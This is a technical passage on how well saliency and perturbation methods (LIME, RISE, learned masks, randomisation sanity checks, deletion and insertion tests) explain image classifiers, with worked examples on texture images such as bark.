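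*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, left open how many samples to use.

When evidence is redundant, LIME's result depends heavily on how much of the image it hides. Suppose each superpixel contains one motif, all altered images get equal weight, and LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of 50%. About 98% of the altered images then keep at least 40 motifs, so classifier B's logit is nearly always 10 and each motif scores about 0.005. If LIME instead hides each superpixel with a probability of 80%, nearly every altered image keeps fewer than 40 motifs, and each motif scores 0.25.

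| Method | Score per motif, classifier A | Score per motif, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one motif | 0.1 | 0 |
| LIME, half hidden | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Shapley values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LIME, 80% hidden | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The quality of the linear fit gives some warning. With half the motifs hidden, the fit explains all of the variation in A's logit but only about 9% in B's.

Superpixels cause another problem on a uniform texture. The algorithm that draws them places borders between unlike areas, but a uniform texture has no such areas, so small fluctuations determine where the borders run. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that noise can greatly change the sizes of superpixels and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. For classifier A, a superpixel with four motifs scores 0.4 and a neighbour with one motif scores 0.1. The heat map shows the larger superpixel as four times as important,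 although the evidence is equally dense in both. Dividing each score by the superpixel's area removes this effect.

The best measurements of how much segmentation matters come from scanned documents. In the preprint *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on the same images and compared how the runs ranked the regions. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). It was 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, and 0.975 with a plain four-by-four grid. Some of the grid's advantage probably comes from having only 16 scores to estimate, since finer grids combined with text boxes were less consistent.

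Rank correlation would be a poor test on a uniform texture. The true scores there are equal, so tiny errors would change the ranking of the regions each time, even with a nearly perfect method. The spread between the lowest and highest scores is more informative.

Telnoff and colleagues also found that superpixels can hide small pieces of evidence. In 15 of 60 documents, LIME ranked a printed identification code first when the regions were drawn around the text. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. They think this happened because the superpixels merged the code with its background. A hairline crack in smooth stone might disappear from a map in the same way.

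For a uniform texture, a regular grid with cells a whole number of periods wide seems better than superpixels. The borders are still arbitrary, but the user knows how they were placed, and can shift the grid by half a cell, run LIME again and see which marks stay in place.

### RISE and areas that happen to be visible

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, uses random masks without superpixels. It makes a grid of seven by seven cells, sets each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask fades the hidden areas to zero. With $N$ masks $m_k$ and an average visibility of $p$, the score of a pixel is

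$$M_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} z(x \odot m_k)\,m_{k,i}.$$

Petsiuk and colleagues used the class probability for $z$, with 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, a pixel's score is roughly the average output over the masks in which it is visible, so a pixel that has no effect on the classifier doesn't score zero.

Suppose one faint crack decides the class, so that the logit is 10 when the crack is visible and 0 when it isn't. The cell with the crack scores 10. If half of the cells are visible at a time, every other cell scores 5, because the crack is visible in half of the masks that show that cell. The other cells score 9 if 90% of the cells are visible at a time, and 2 if 20% are.

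Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution and advises keeping between 20% and 50% of the image visible. The thesis says that the effect diminishes as the number of masks grows. More masks do reduce the chance differences between irrelevant cells, some of which happen to appear with the crack more often than others, but the common score of 5 remains. Subtracting the average output over the masks that hide each cell removes this common score, so the crack scores 10 and every other cell scores 0.

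On a texture, this background score can be much larger than the differences between pixels' scores. Suppose the masks hide each motif and each gap between motifs independently, half of the time. For classifier A, a motif scores 5.05 and a gap scores 5.00. With 4,000 masks, chance makes each score vary by about 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference between them. Most of this variation comes from dividing by the expected number of masks that show a pixel. Dividing by the actual number reduces the variation to about 0.01. For classifier B, motifs and gaps both score about 9.99, and the true difference is only about 0.003.

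Petsiuk and colleagues show noise in the background of their maps of object photographs, and they attribute it partly to limited sampling. A map of a texture could be almost entirely noise.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to search for the best mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a value $m_i$ between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and look for the smallest deletion that makes the classifier's score collapse:

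$$\min_m \;\; \lambda\sum_i (1-m_i) + z(x_m).$$

Here $x_m$ is the image blended with the fill according to the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deleting a pixel. The reverse version searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score. Fong and Vedaldi used the class probability for $z$ and took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so this method needs access to gradients. They also added a penalty for abrupt changes in the mask.

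The preserving search directly addresses redundancy. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that proposes a similar method with 2,000 steps, points out that a pixel can get a high sensitivity score even when the same information exists elsewhere in the image. For classifier B, the preserving search correctly finds that 40 motifs are enough, which neither occlusion nor Shapley values show.

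The search can't determine which 40 motifs to keep, though. Dimming all 100 motifs to 40% strength preserves the logit just as well and keeps the same total amount of the image. Fong and Vedaldi's penalty for abrupt changes would favour this even mask. Trędowicz and colleagues' method tends to produce masks whose values are close to fully on or fully off, so it would more likely pick 40 particular motifs. They report that their masks are stable across random starting points, but they used mostly object photographs, which may have a single best region, unlike an even texture.

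For classifier A, each motif adds 0.1 to the logit, so the best mask keeps all 100 motifs if the penalty for keeping each one is below 0.1, and none if it is above.

Fong and Vedaldi start their search from a disc in the centre of the image. On a texture, a central blob in the finished mask could therefore be a remnant of that disc. A second search starting from a corner would help show whether it is.

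### What fills the gap

All these methods replace the removed pixels with something else, and the classifier responds to both the removal and the replacement. Li and colleagues warn that altered images can fall outside what the classifier has learned, so its output can change enormously even when the removed pixels were unimportant.

A black patch adds a strong edge to a textured image. If the texture's brightness ranges from 0.48 to 0.52, the brightness changes by about 0.5 at the patch's border, about 12 times the texture's full range. A classifier that responds to edges may react mostly to the patch's outline. When Fong and Vedaldi used a constant fill, one search produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was meant to find. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) applied LIME to tissue images with a black fill, which may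 have introduced the same problem.

Filling the square with the average brightness of 0.50 limits the step to 0.02, but the resulting flat patch might still count as evidence for a smoother material.

Blurring avoids hard edges, but coarse patterns largely survive it, as they do in a blurred reference image. Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. At 10 pixels, the blur would leave 82% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 100 pixels. It would also turn random pixel noise into a new, coarser texture of soft blotches with about one thirty-fifth of the original contrast. A classifier trained on faint patterns might respond to that texture.

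Blurring works much better on a faint isolated spot. It leaves a spot 6 pixels wide with less than 5% of its contrast at the centre and creates no new edge. But Petsiuk and colleagues found blurring ineffective for removing small regions of object photographs, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

Inpainting uses an algorithm, often a generative model, to fill the gap with something that fits the rest of the picture. Samek and colleagues mention it as a way to avoid the visual artefacts of grey patches. If the removed region contained a lump in otherwise ordinary tissue, the algorithm may well fill it with ordinary tissue, as the test requires. But the most plausible filling for a gap in bark is more bark, so inpainting can restore the pattern that the test removed. Classifier A's score for a missing motif would then drop from 0.1 to 0.

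The fill that Trędowicz and colleagues use has a similar weakness. They mix a blurred copy of the image with a heavily distorted one, because blurring alone can leave texture statistics and colour correlations intact. The distortions include flips, warps and colour changes. These may make a dog hard to recognise, but bark is still recognisable after it has been flipped and warped.

### Choosing a fill and checking it

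A good starting point is to ask what the image would look like without the structure. An isolated spot or crack would be replaced by the surrounding surface, so inpainting or a blur much wider than the structure is suitable. Inpainting is a poor choice for a pattern that fills the frame, because the surroundings contain the pattern too. A better replacement is the local average colour, taken over at least one full period and faded in at the border of the patch. A Gaussian blur gives nearly the same result if its standard deviation is at least half the period, since it leaves less than 1% of the pattern's contrast.

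A useful check before making the map is to fill the whole image and run the classifier once on the result. If the logit for the class stays high, the fill has not removed the evidence for that class, and scores based on that fill will be too low.

The next check is to repeat the map with a second fill that is likely to fail in a different way. If the first fill was a flat average, the second could be random noise with the same average and contrast as the texture. In a similar test, Fong and Vedaldi simplified their learned masks and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using a constant colour, noise and blur in turn. The classifier's score fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks' effect did not depend on one particular fill.

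On an even texture, maps made with different patches can look the same even when their raw scores differ, so the scores need comparing too. Suppose a black patch lowers the logit by 3.0 wherever it is placed, and an average-coloured patch lowers it by 0.3. Both maps are uniform and would look the same, but most of the black patch's effect came from its colour or its border. Drawing only the patch's outline and leaving the texture inside intact can separate these two causes. If the outline alone lowers the logit by nearly 3.0, the black-patch map shows the classifier's response to new edges and very little about the texture.

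## Checking that the map reflects the classifier and not visible contrast

A saliency map may follow the ridges in a photograph of bark because the classifier relies on them, or because the saliency method copied them from the photograph. Both cases can produce the same-looking map, so the user needs control maps, made without using the trained classifier, to tell them apart.

### Three comparisons

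The control that takes the least work is an edge filter, such as the Laplace filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is 0 in a flat area and −5 just inside the straight border of a spot with value 130 on a background of 125. Where a black square meets a white one, the result is 255 or −255, which is 51 times as large in absolute value. The absolute values therefore form a map of local contrast.

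The second control uses the image itself as the map, scoring each pixel by its brightness. Comparing a saliency map with this control helps identify maps that mostly copy brightness, as gradient times input can on images of bark.

For the third control, the user replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and runs the same saliency method on the same image. This requires access to the weights, so someone who can reach the classifier only through an online service can use only the first two controls.

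The user then measures how similar the classifier's map is to each control, over many images and several sets of random weights, and reports the numbers with the map. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variation and pattern of two maps in small windows. Reporting more than one measure is useful because the results can differ. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a preprint that runs this check on a new type of classifier, reports greater similarity with Pearson correlation, which uses the pixels' scores themselves, than with rank correlation.

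A map that resembles the edge filter's output may still be right, since a classifier of cracked glazes should use edges. But if a network with random weights gives nearly the same map, the trained weights had little effect on the map. Researchers studying mammograms use a related control, a conspicuity map computed from the image alone.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the comparison with random weights as a test of saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the layer nearest the pixels, and made a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

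A second test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and the sharper version of Grad-CAM that uses it hardly changed when the weights were random. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network that estimated children's age from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

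This happens because Guided Backpropagation deletes negative gradients at each active ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient flows back through every active ReLU unchanged. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the result is a partial reconstruction of the image, unrelated to the network's decision. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that modify the backward pass and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights in later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still describes insensitivity to later layers as a key challenge for such methods.

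After randomisation, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed a recognisable bird, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of their signed scores dropped to zero almost at once.

A simplified piece of bark shows how both can happen. Suppose ridges have a brightness of 0.80 and fissures 0.10, and two random networks each assign every pixel a gradient of +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Gradient times input then scores the ridges at +0.08 or −0.08 and the fissures at +0.01 or −0.01. The signs in the two maps are unrelated, so the correlation between the maps is about zero. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, and both then show the bark's ridges and fissures.

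Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much of this similarity comes from multiplying by the input. When they left the multiplier out of Integrated Gradients, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half. The rank correlation was near zero with or without the multiplier. Whether the standard version of the method appears to reflect the classifier could therefore depend on which measure is reported.

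### Why an untrained network finds edges

Even without a multiplier, the map still partly resembles the image, because a convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues analysed this in a network with one filter, three pixels wide, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights linking it to neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. The gradient is therefore the same throughout a smooth area, where the ReLU is active everywhere or nowhere, but changes at an edge, where the ReLU is active on only one side.

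The strength of the contrast matters here too. Suppose the filter's weights add up to 0.5 and the average brightness is 0.5, so a flat surface gives a response of 0.25. A faint pattern that moves the response by 0.02 never pushes it below zero, and the gradient map is uniform. A strong pattern that moves it by 0.4 switches the ReLU on and off, and appears in the map. This network has learned nothing, yet its map shows the strong pattern and omits the faint one. (If the weights add up to zero, both patterns appear equally.)

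Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity measures by comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure gave a similarity within 0.002 of zero. But noise is a lenient comparison because it lacks the border effects and checkerboards that padding and strides cause in the maps of both a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture. On an even texture, these patterns may be most of what both maps show.

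### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images alone can make a saliency method fail a sanity check. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method works perfectly.

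Some tasks were designed so that the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image held two small photographs, and only the one from a particular group of classes determined the label. An image with an espresso and a baboon, for instance, was labeled "espresso". The random network's map covered both photographs. After training, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. So Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, at least on these tasks. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, and the network for the paired photographs reached an accuracy of only about 0.77.

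Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject its use for ranking methods. One of their reasons is that noise gets the best score. In each window, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the averages of maps $A$ and $B$ by a second factor that compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}.$$

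Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two maps rise and fall together, var is the variance of each map, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero. A method that produced new random noise for every network would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. The speckle in gradient maps improves their scores in the same way.

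Binder and colleagues' other reason is that randomising the top of a network changes less than one might expect. The untouched lower layers still respond strongly in some places and weakly in others, and random weights above them tend to preserve that difference. They prove that if one group of features is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one in a randomly weighted neuron. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

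Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), both of which do poorly in the randomisation test, beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches. Several of them helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their mathematical points hold regardless. They recommend keeping the signs of the scores, citing a 2018 reply in which Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, found that their method passes the randomisation test when the signs are kept.

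### When the correct map is uniform

Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies even more strongly to textures. On an even texture, the correct map for a classifier that uses the whole frame is nearly uniform. An untrained convolutional network treats every repeat of a motif alike, apart from border and stride effects, so its correct map is nearly uniform too. A faithful method therefore produces similar maps for the two networks, as does a method that ignores the classifier, so the test has very little power to distinguish the two methods.

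Worse, the result can depend on how the user prepares the maps. Suppose the hundred-cell example has two maps, one from a trained classifier and one from a random network. In both maps, every cell should have the same score, but independent sampling noise in each map spreads the scores between 0.099 and 0.101. The usual value of $C$, for maps scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.0009.

| Preparation and measure | Similarity of the two maps | Apparent result |
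|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by the highest, SSIM over the whole grid | about 0.97 | Fail |
| Scores stretched from lowest to highest, SSIM over the whole grid | about 0.01 | Pass |
| Rank correlation | usually between −0.2 and 0.2 | Pass |

Both passes come from noise. The raw scores may differ between the two networks, since random weights could give each motif a score of 0.03 instead of 0.1. But this difference only shows that the logit changed, which we can see without a map.

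The test can still detect differences within each motif. In a scaly texture, a trained classifier may rely on the rims of the scales while a random network responds to their centres, and a method with fine enough resolution could show this. To test the method across the whole frame, the user could adapt the paired design by placing bark beside cloth and letting only the bark determine the label. The maps should then highlight both halves for the random network and only the bark for the trained one. Passing would show that the method can reflect what a texture classifier relies on, but it wouldn't validate any particular uniform map.

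Comparing the maps with those from a second network trained on shuffled labels may also help. That network has to memorise individual photographs of bark, so it can't rely on the statistics they share and may instead use a knot or a scratch in each one. Its maps could then be patchy, while those of the properly trained network are even. Nobody seems to have established that this happens reliably with textures, and the test requires training the second network.

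### The watermark study

The randomisation test compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing. In practice, people more often need to know which of several plausible cues a trained network has learned. In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to spot a photographer's watermark that had revealed the class in pictures of horses and cars. In the preprint *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

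The study used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The study trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations per split.

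To confirm that the first group of networks used the watermark, Clark and colleagues measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a random dog photograph gets a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. These networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and class, but 0.79 when the watermark was balanced and 0.86 when it was absent. Networks trained on balanced watermarks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

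They then added the watermark to every test photograph and used five methods to make maps with and without it. Deconvolution is related to Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP to Integrated Gradients. The two forms of LRP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, pass the output score back through the network but divide it by different rules. The table shows the average score of a watermark pixel divided by the average for all pixels, for cat photographs with the watermark.

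| Map | Trained with watermark tied to class | Trained with balanced watermark | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24 with the five methods. Across all images and networks, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the training data had tied the watermark to the class or balanced it explained at most 3%. The difference between these two kinds of network was in the right direction for every method, but it was far too small to identify the kind of network from one map.

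The highest ratios came from networks trained on images without watermarks. Someone reading their maps in the usual way would conclude that these networks relied on the watermark most, even though they had no chance to learn it as a cue.

### What the watermark scores mean

Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structure in the test image affects the maps much more than anything the network has learned. The effect of image structure is well supported, but the claim that learning matters less depends on what a map should show, because a classifier can make good use of a pixel that carries no information about the class.

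Suppose a watermark adds 0.3 to the brightness of a pixel on a dog's ear, and a nearby background pixel shows whether the watermark is present. The classifier can recover the ear's true brightness by using the background pixel to decide when to subtract 0.3. Statisticians call the background pixel a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but changing it changes the output, so a faithful map should mark it. The watermark's score in the balanced networks could therefore be partly correct.

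The same goes for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images and 0.85 on images with the tied watermark, so the watermark clearly affected them. Judging faithfulness would require comparing the watermark's score in each map with the change it causes in the logit. The study mainly tests whether a high score identifies a cue for the class, and the results show that it does not.

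The five methods are also less independent than they look. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply gradients by the input or its distance from a reference, and Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP-ε equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without added constants. Clark and colleagues retrained their networks with the colour scale reversed, so that white was 0 and black was 1, and accuracy hardly changed. But in networks whose training data included watermarks, the pale watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. It still raised the score with Deconvolution and the edge filter. The multiplication would produce this reversal, since a pale watermark is now close to zero.

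The study used absolute values throughout and ran every method at its default settings. In the first dataset the watermark is evidence for "dog", so a signed map might have separated the networks better, just as keeping the signs helped in the randomisation test. Default settings are reasonable for learning what ordinary users will see, but they give weaker evidence of what the methods can do. The study also used only small convolutional networks.

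### The lightness study

A second experiment in the same preprint is closer to the case of texture-like images because it changed the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In one dataset, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In a second, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In a third, they gave all the photographs the same distribution of lightness.

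Networks trained on the first dataset relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 on similar images to 0.64 on the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues then measured what share of each map's total score went to the lightness values rather than to hue or saturation. With four of the five methods, that share was larger in lightened photographs and smaller in darkened ones, regardless of which dataset the network was trained on.

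The average lightness was 1/3 in the darkened photographs and 2/3 in the lightened ones. With equal gradients, gradient times input would give lightness twice the score in the lightened photographs, so multiplying by the input could account for much of this result too. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave a different result. Its lightness share rose for both dark and light photographs, but only in the networks that had learned lightness as a cue, as one would hope.

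### From conspicuous structure to faint evidence

The watermark study doesn't test whether saliency maps neglect low-contrast evidence, because its watermark was always easy to see. The scores are relative, so a conspicuous structure lowers the scores of everything else, but the loss can be small. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%. With a ratio of 2, it gets 24% of the total score, and the remaining pixels still average 86% of what they would get if every pixel scored the same.

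It is still reasonable to expect some methods to neglect faint evidence. This could happen in the way the single-filter calculation shows, or because a multiplier is measured from a reference close to the background. But a small score for a faint spot may also be correct if the spot adds little to the logit. To test for neglect directly, researchers could tie a watermark to the class and make it fainter in steps, retraining the network each time and checking that the network still relies on the watermark. If the watermark's score fell much faster than its effect on the logit, the method would be neglecting faint evidence. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background, which would serve the same purpose.

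For a user with a single photograph of bark, the better-supported warning is about conspicuous extras, such as a strip of tape, a bright patch of lichen or a reflection. If the map highlights one of these, but it stands out just as strongly in the edge filter's output or in the image itself, the map gives little reason to think the classifier learned it as a sign of the species. A quick check is to add a similar strip of tape to photographs of several species and see whether the logits move towards one of them.

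## Testing a map by removing and restoring pixels

A map can differ clearly from an edge filter's output and from an untrained network's map and still highlight the wrong places. A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the map's highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the classifier's output falls. If removing random pixels lowers the output at least as much, either the map doesn't highlight what the classifier uses or the classifier uses the whole image evenly, and on textures it is hard to tell which.

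### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests together with RISE. In the deletion test, a program replaces pixels with a fill, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and runs the classifier again after each step. It then plots the output against the share of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

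The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the output during removal. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $K$ is the last step,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(z(x^{(0)}) - z(x^{(k)})\big).$$

A higher AOPC is better. If removal continues until nothing is left, AOPC contains the same information as the deletion area. If removal stops earlier, the stopping point affects the result.

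In the hundred-cell example, we divide the logits by 10 so that both curves start at 1. Removing the motifs one at a time lowers classifier A's curve in a straight line to 0, so the area under it is 0.5. Classifier B's curve stays at 1 for the first 60 removals and falls to 0 over the last 40, so its area is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. In the original logits, AOPC is 5 for A and about 2 for B. If removal stops after 30 motifs, AOPC is 1.5 for A and 0 for B.

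These numbers are the same for every order of removal, so not even the correct map can score better than a random one on either classifier.

A map that only ties with random orders is therefore not necessarily bad. Suppose that only one of the 100 cells matters, and removing it drops the logit from 10 to 0. Random orders then give an average area of 0.5, the same as for classifier A. But the area now depends on how early that cell is removed, and its standard deviation between orders is about 0.29, compared with zero for A. A map that ranks the cell first gets an area close to 0. Running several random orders on one image can thus show whether any ranking could have done better.

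The areas also depend on which output the program records. If it records the probability instead of the logit, the areas for A and B become 0.93 and 0.97, so the two classifiers look nearly alike.

If insertion and deletion use the same fill, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first produces the same images as deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first, in reverse order. A map's insertion area therefore equals the deletion area of the same map with its ranking reversed. A reversed random ranking is still random, so random maps should get the same average area on both tests. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and the equality doesn't hold for that combination.

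### Retraining and debiased removal

When pixels are removed, the classifier's output may fall just because holes in an image are unfamiliar to it, as with perturbation maps. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with this. The user makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy drops further than after random removal, the pixels the map scored highest were useful for classification. The new network is familiar with holes, but the user must train one for every method and every share of pixels, and usually several to average out chance.

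ROAR measures what a new network can still learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. This is a serious problem for images with repeated structure. Suppose the task is to distinguish images with 100 motifs from images with none. After the user removes 90 motifs from every image that has them, a new network can still learn to detect the remaining 10. Its accuracy can stay at 100% until the last motif is removed, regardless of which map was used to set the order.

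The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map marks the dark bands of a banded cloth, filling them with grey leaves grey bands, which a retrained network can recognise. Accuracy could then stay the same even if the map marked the evidence perfectly.

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022 to reduce this leak. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting the four nearest double, and adds a little noise. It solves for all the removed pixels together, so the filled area blends smoothly into its surroundings and its outline is hard to detect. It tests the original classifier without retraining it, which saves nearly all of ROAR's computing time.

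On a texture, though, the effect of ROAD's fill depends heavily on the shape of the hole. In smooth stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, the fill uses neighbouring pixels to restore about 80% of a single missing pixel's contrast, but it turns a hole several stripes wide into a mostly smooth patch. Removing scattered pixels therefore leaves much more of the texture than removing the same number in one block. A map that marks compact regions may score better than a random map of scattered pixels for that reason alone.

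### Grad-CAM on hands, bark and leaves

Three preprints from 2026 report deletion and insertion tests with similar protocols, each on 200 test images. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) covers a network that recognises 38 hand signs. The other two concern textures. Ali and colleagues tested their bark classifier, and *AgroVisNet* covers a classifier of leaf and root disease. Each study compared the pixel orders from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant designed for evidence in several separate places, with a random order. Ahmed and Syfullah co-wrote all three preprints, so the studies aren't independent.

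| Images and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Bark, deletion | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.342 |
| Leaf disease, deletion | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Hand signs, insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Bark, insertion | 0.476 | 0.454 | 0.354 |
| Leaf disease, insertion | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

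The hand signs are the easy case because the evidence is in one compact region and most of the frame is clothing, furniture or wall. Grad-CAM's deletion area is 62% smaller than the random one on the hand signs, but only 13% smaller on bark. Ali and colleagues expect a modest gap like this for a texture classifier whose evidence is spread across the trunk. This agrees with the hundred-cell example, where the gap is zero.

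The difference of 0.044 in deletion area between Grad-CAM and the random baseline on bark images is probably real. Ali and colleagues report Grad-CAM's area as 0.298 ± 0.154. If 0.154 is the standard deviation across the 200 images, and the baseline's areas vary about as much, the difference is nearly three standard errors.

Comparing the areas under the curves between studies is less useful, because all three studies recorded probabilities and the bark network's training discouraged very high ones, so its curves start lower. Only the comparison with the random baseline within each study is very informative.

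The leaf result is unusual because both maps did clearly worse than random on deletion but slightly better than random on insertion. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing a compact region leaves most of the informative texture in place. The preprint therefore treats insertion as the better test for such images and concludes that the maps are faithful.

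### Why the leaf maps did worse than random

Distributed evidence explains why a map might fail to beat random, but not why it would lose by such a wide margin. If every part of the leaf were equally useful, removing any part would do equal damage, and the areas would match.

The area of 0.225 for random removal is also surprisingly low. The classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1 on most intact images, so this area means that the probability drops sharply once about a quarter of the pixels are removed, even though about three quarters of the pixels in every part of the leaf remain. A classifier that does not depend on any particular region should tolerate this loss, unless removing scattered pixels does some other kind of damage.

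The shape of the removed region could explain that damage. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order takes out whole areas, while removing individual pixels in random order leaves tiny holes everywhere. Suppose each motif in the hundred-cell example consists of four quarters, and the classifiers count a motif only if all four are visible. Removing half of the image in whole motifs leaves 50 motifs intact. Removing half of the quarters at random leaves about 6, because each motif survives with probability $(1/2)^4$.

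| Classifier | Area, whole motifs removed | Area, scattered quarters removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.36 |

With a single fill, these areas apply to both tests, so a map that marks compact regions does worse than scattered removal on deletion and better on insertion, even if its regions are chosen blindly. The leaf maps show this pattern, so their small advantage on insertion is weak evidence that they mark the right regions. An intact block of leaf may be enough for the classifier, wherever the block is.

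The preprint's robustness tests support this explanation. When the researchers added noise to the test images, accuracy fell to 67% at the third of five strengths and to 20% at the strongest. Darkening the images cut accuracy to 23% at the strongest setting. Holes scattered over the leaf, especially dark ones, would act much like noise.

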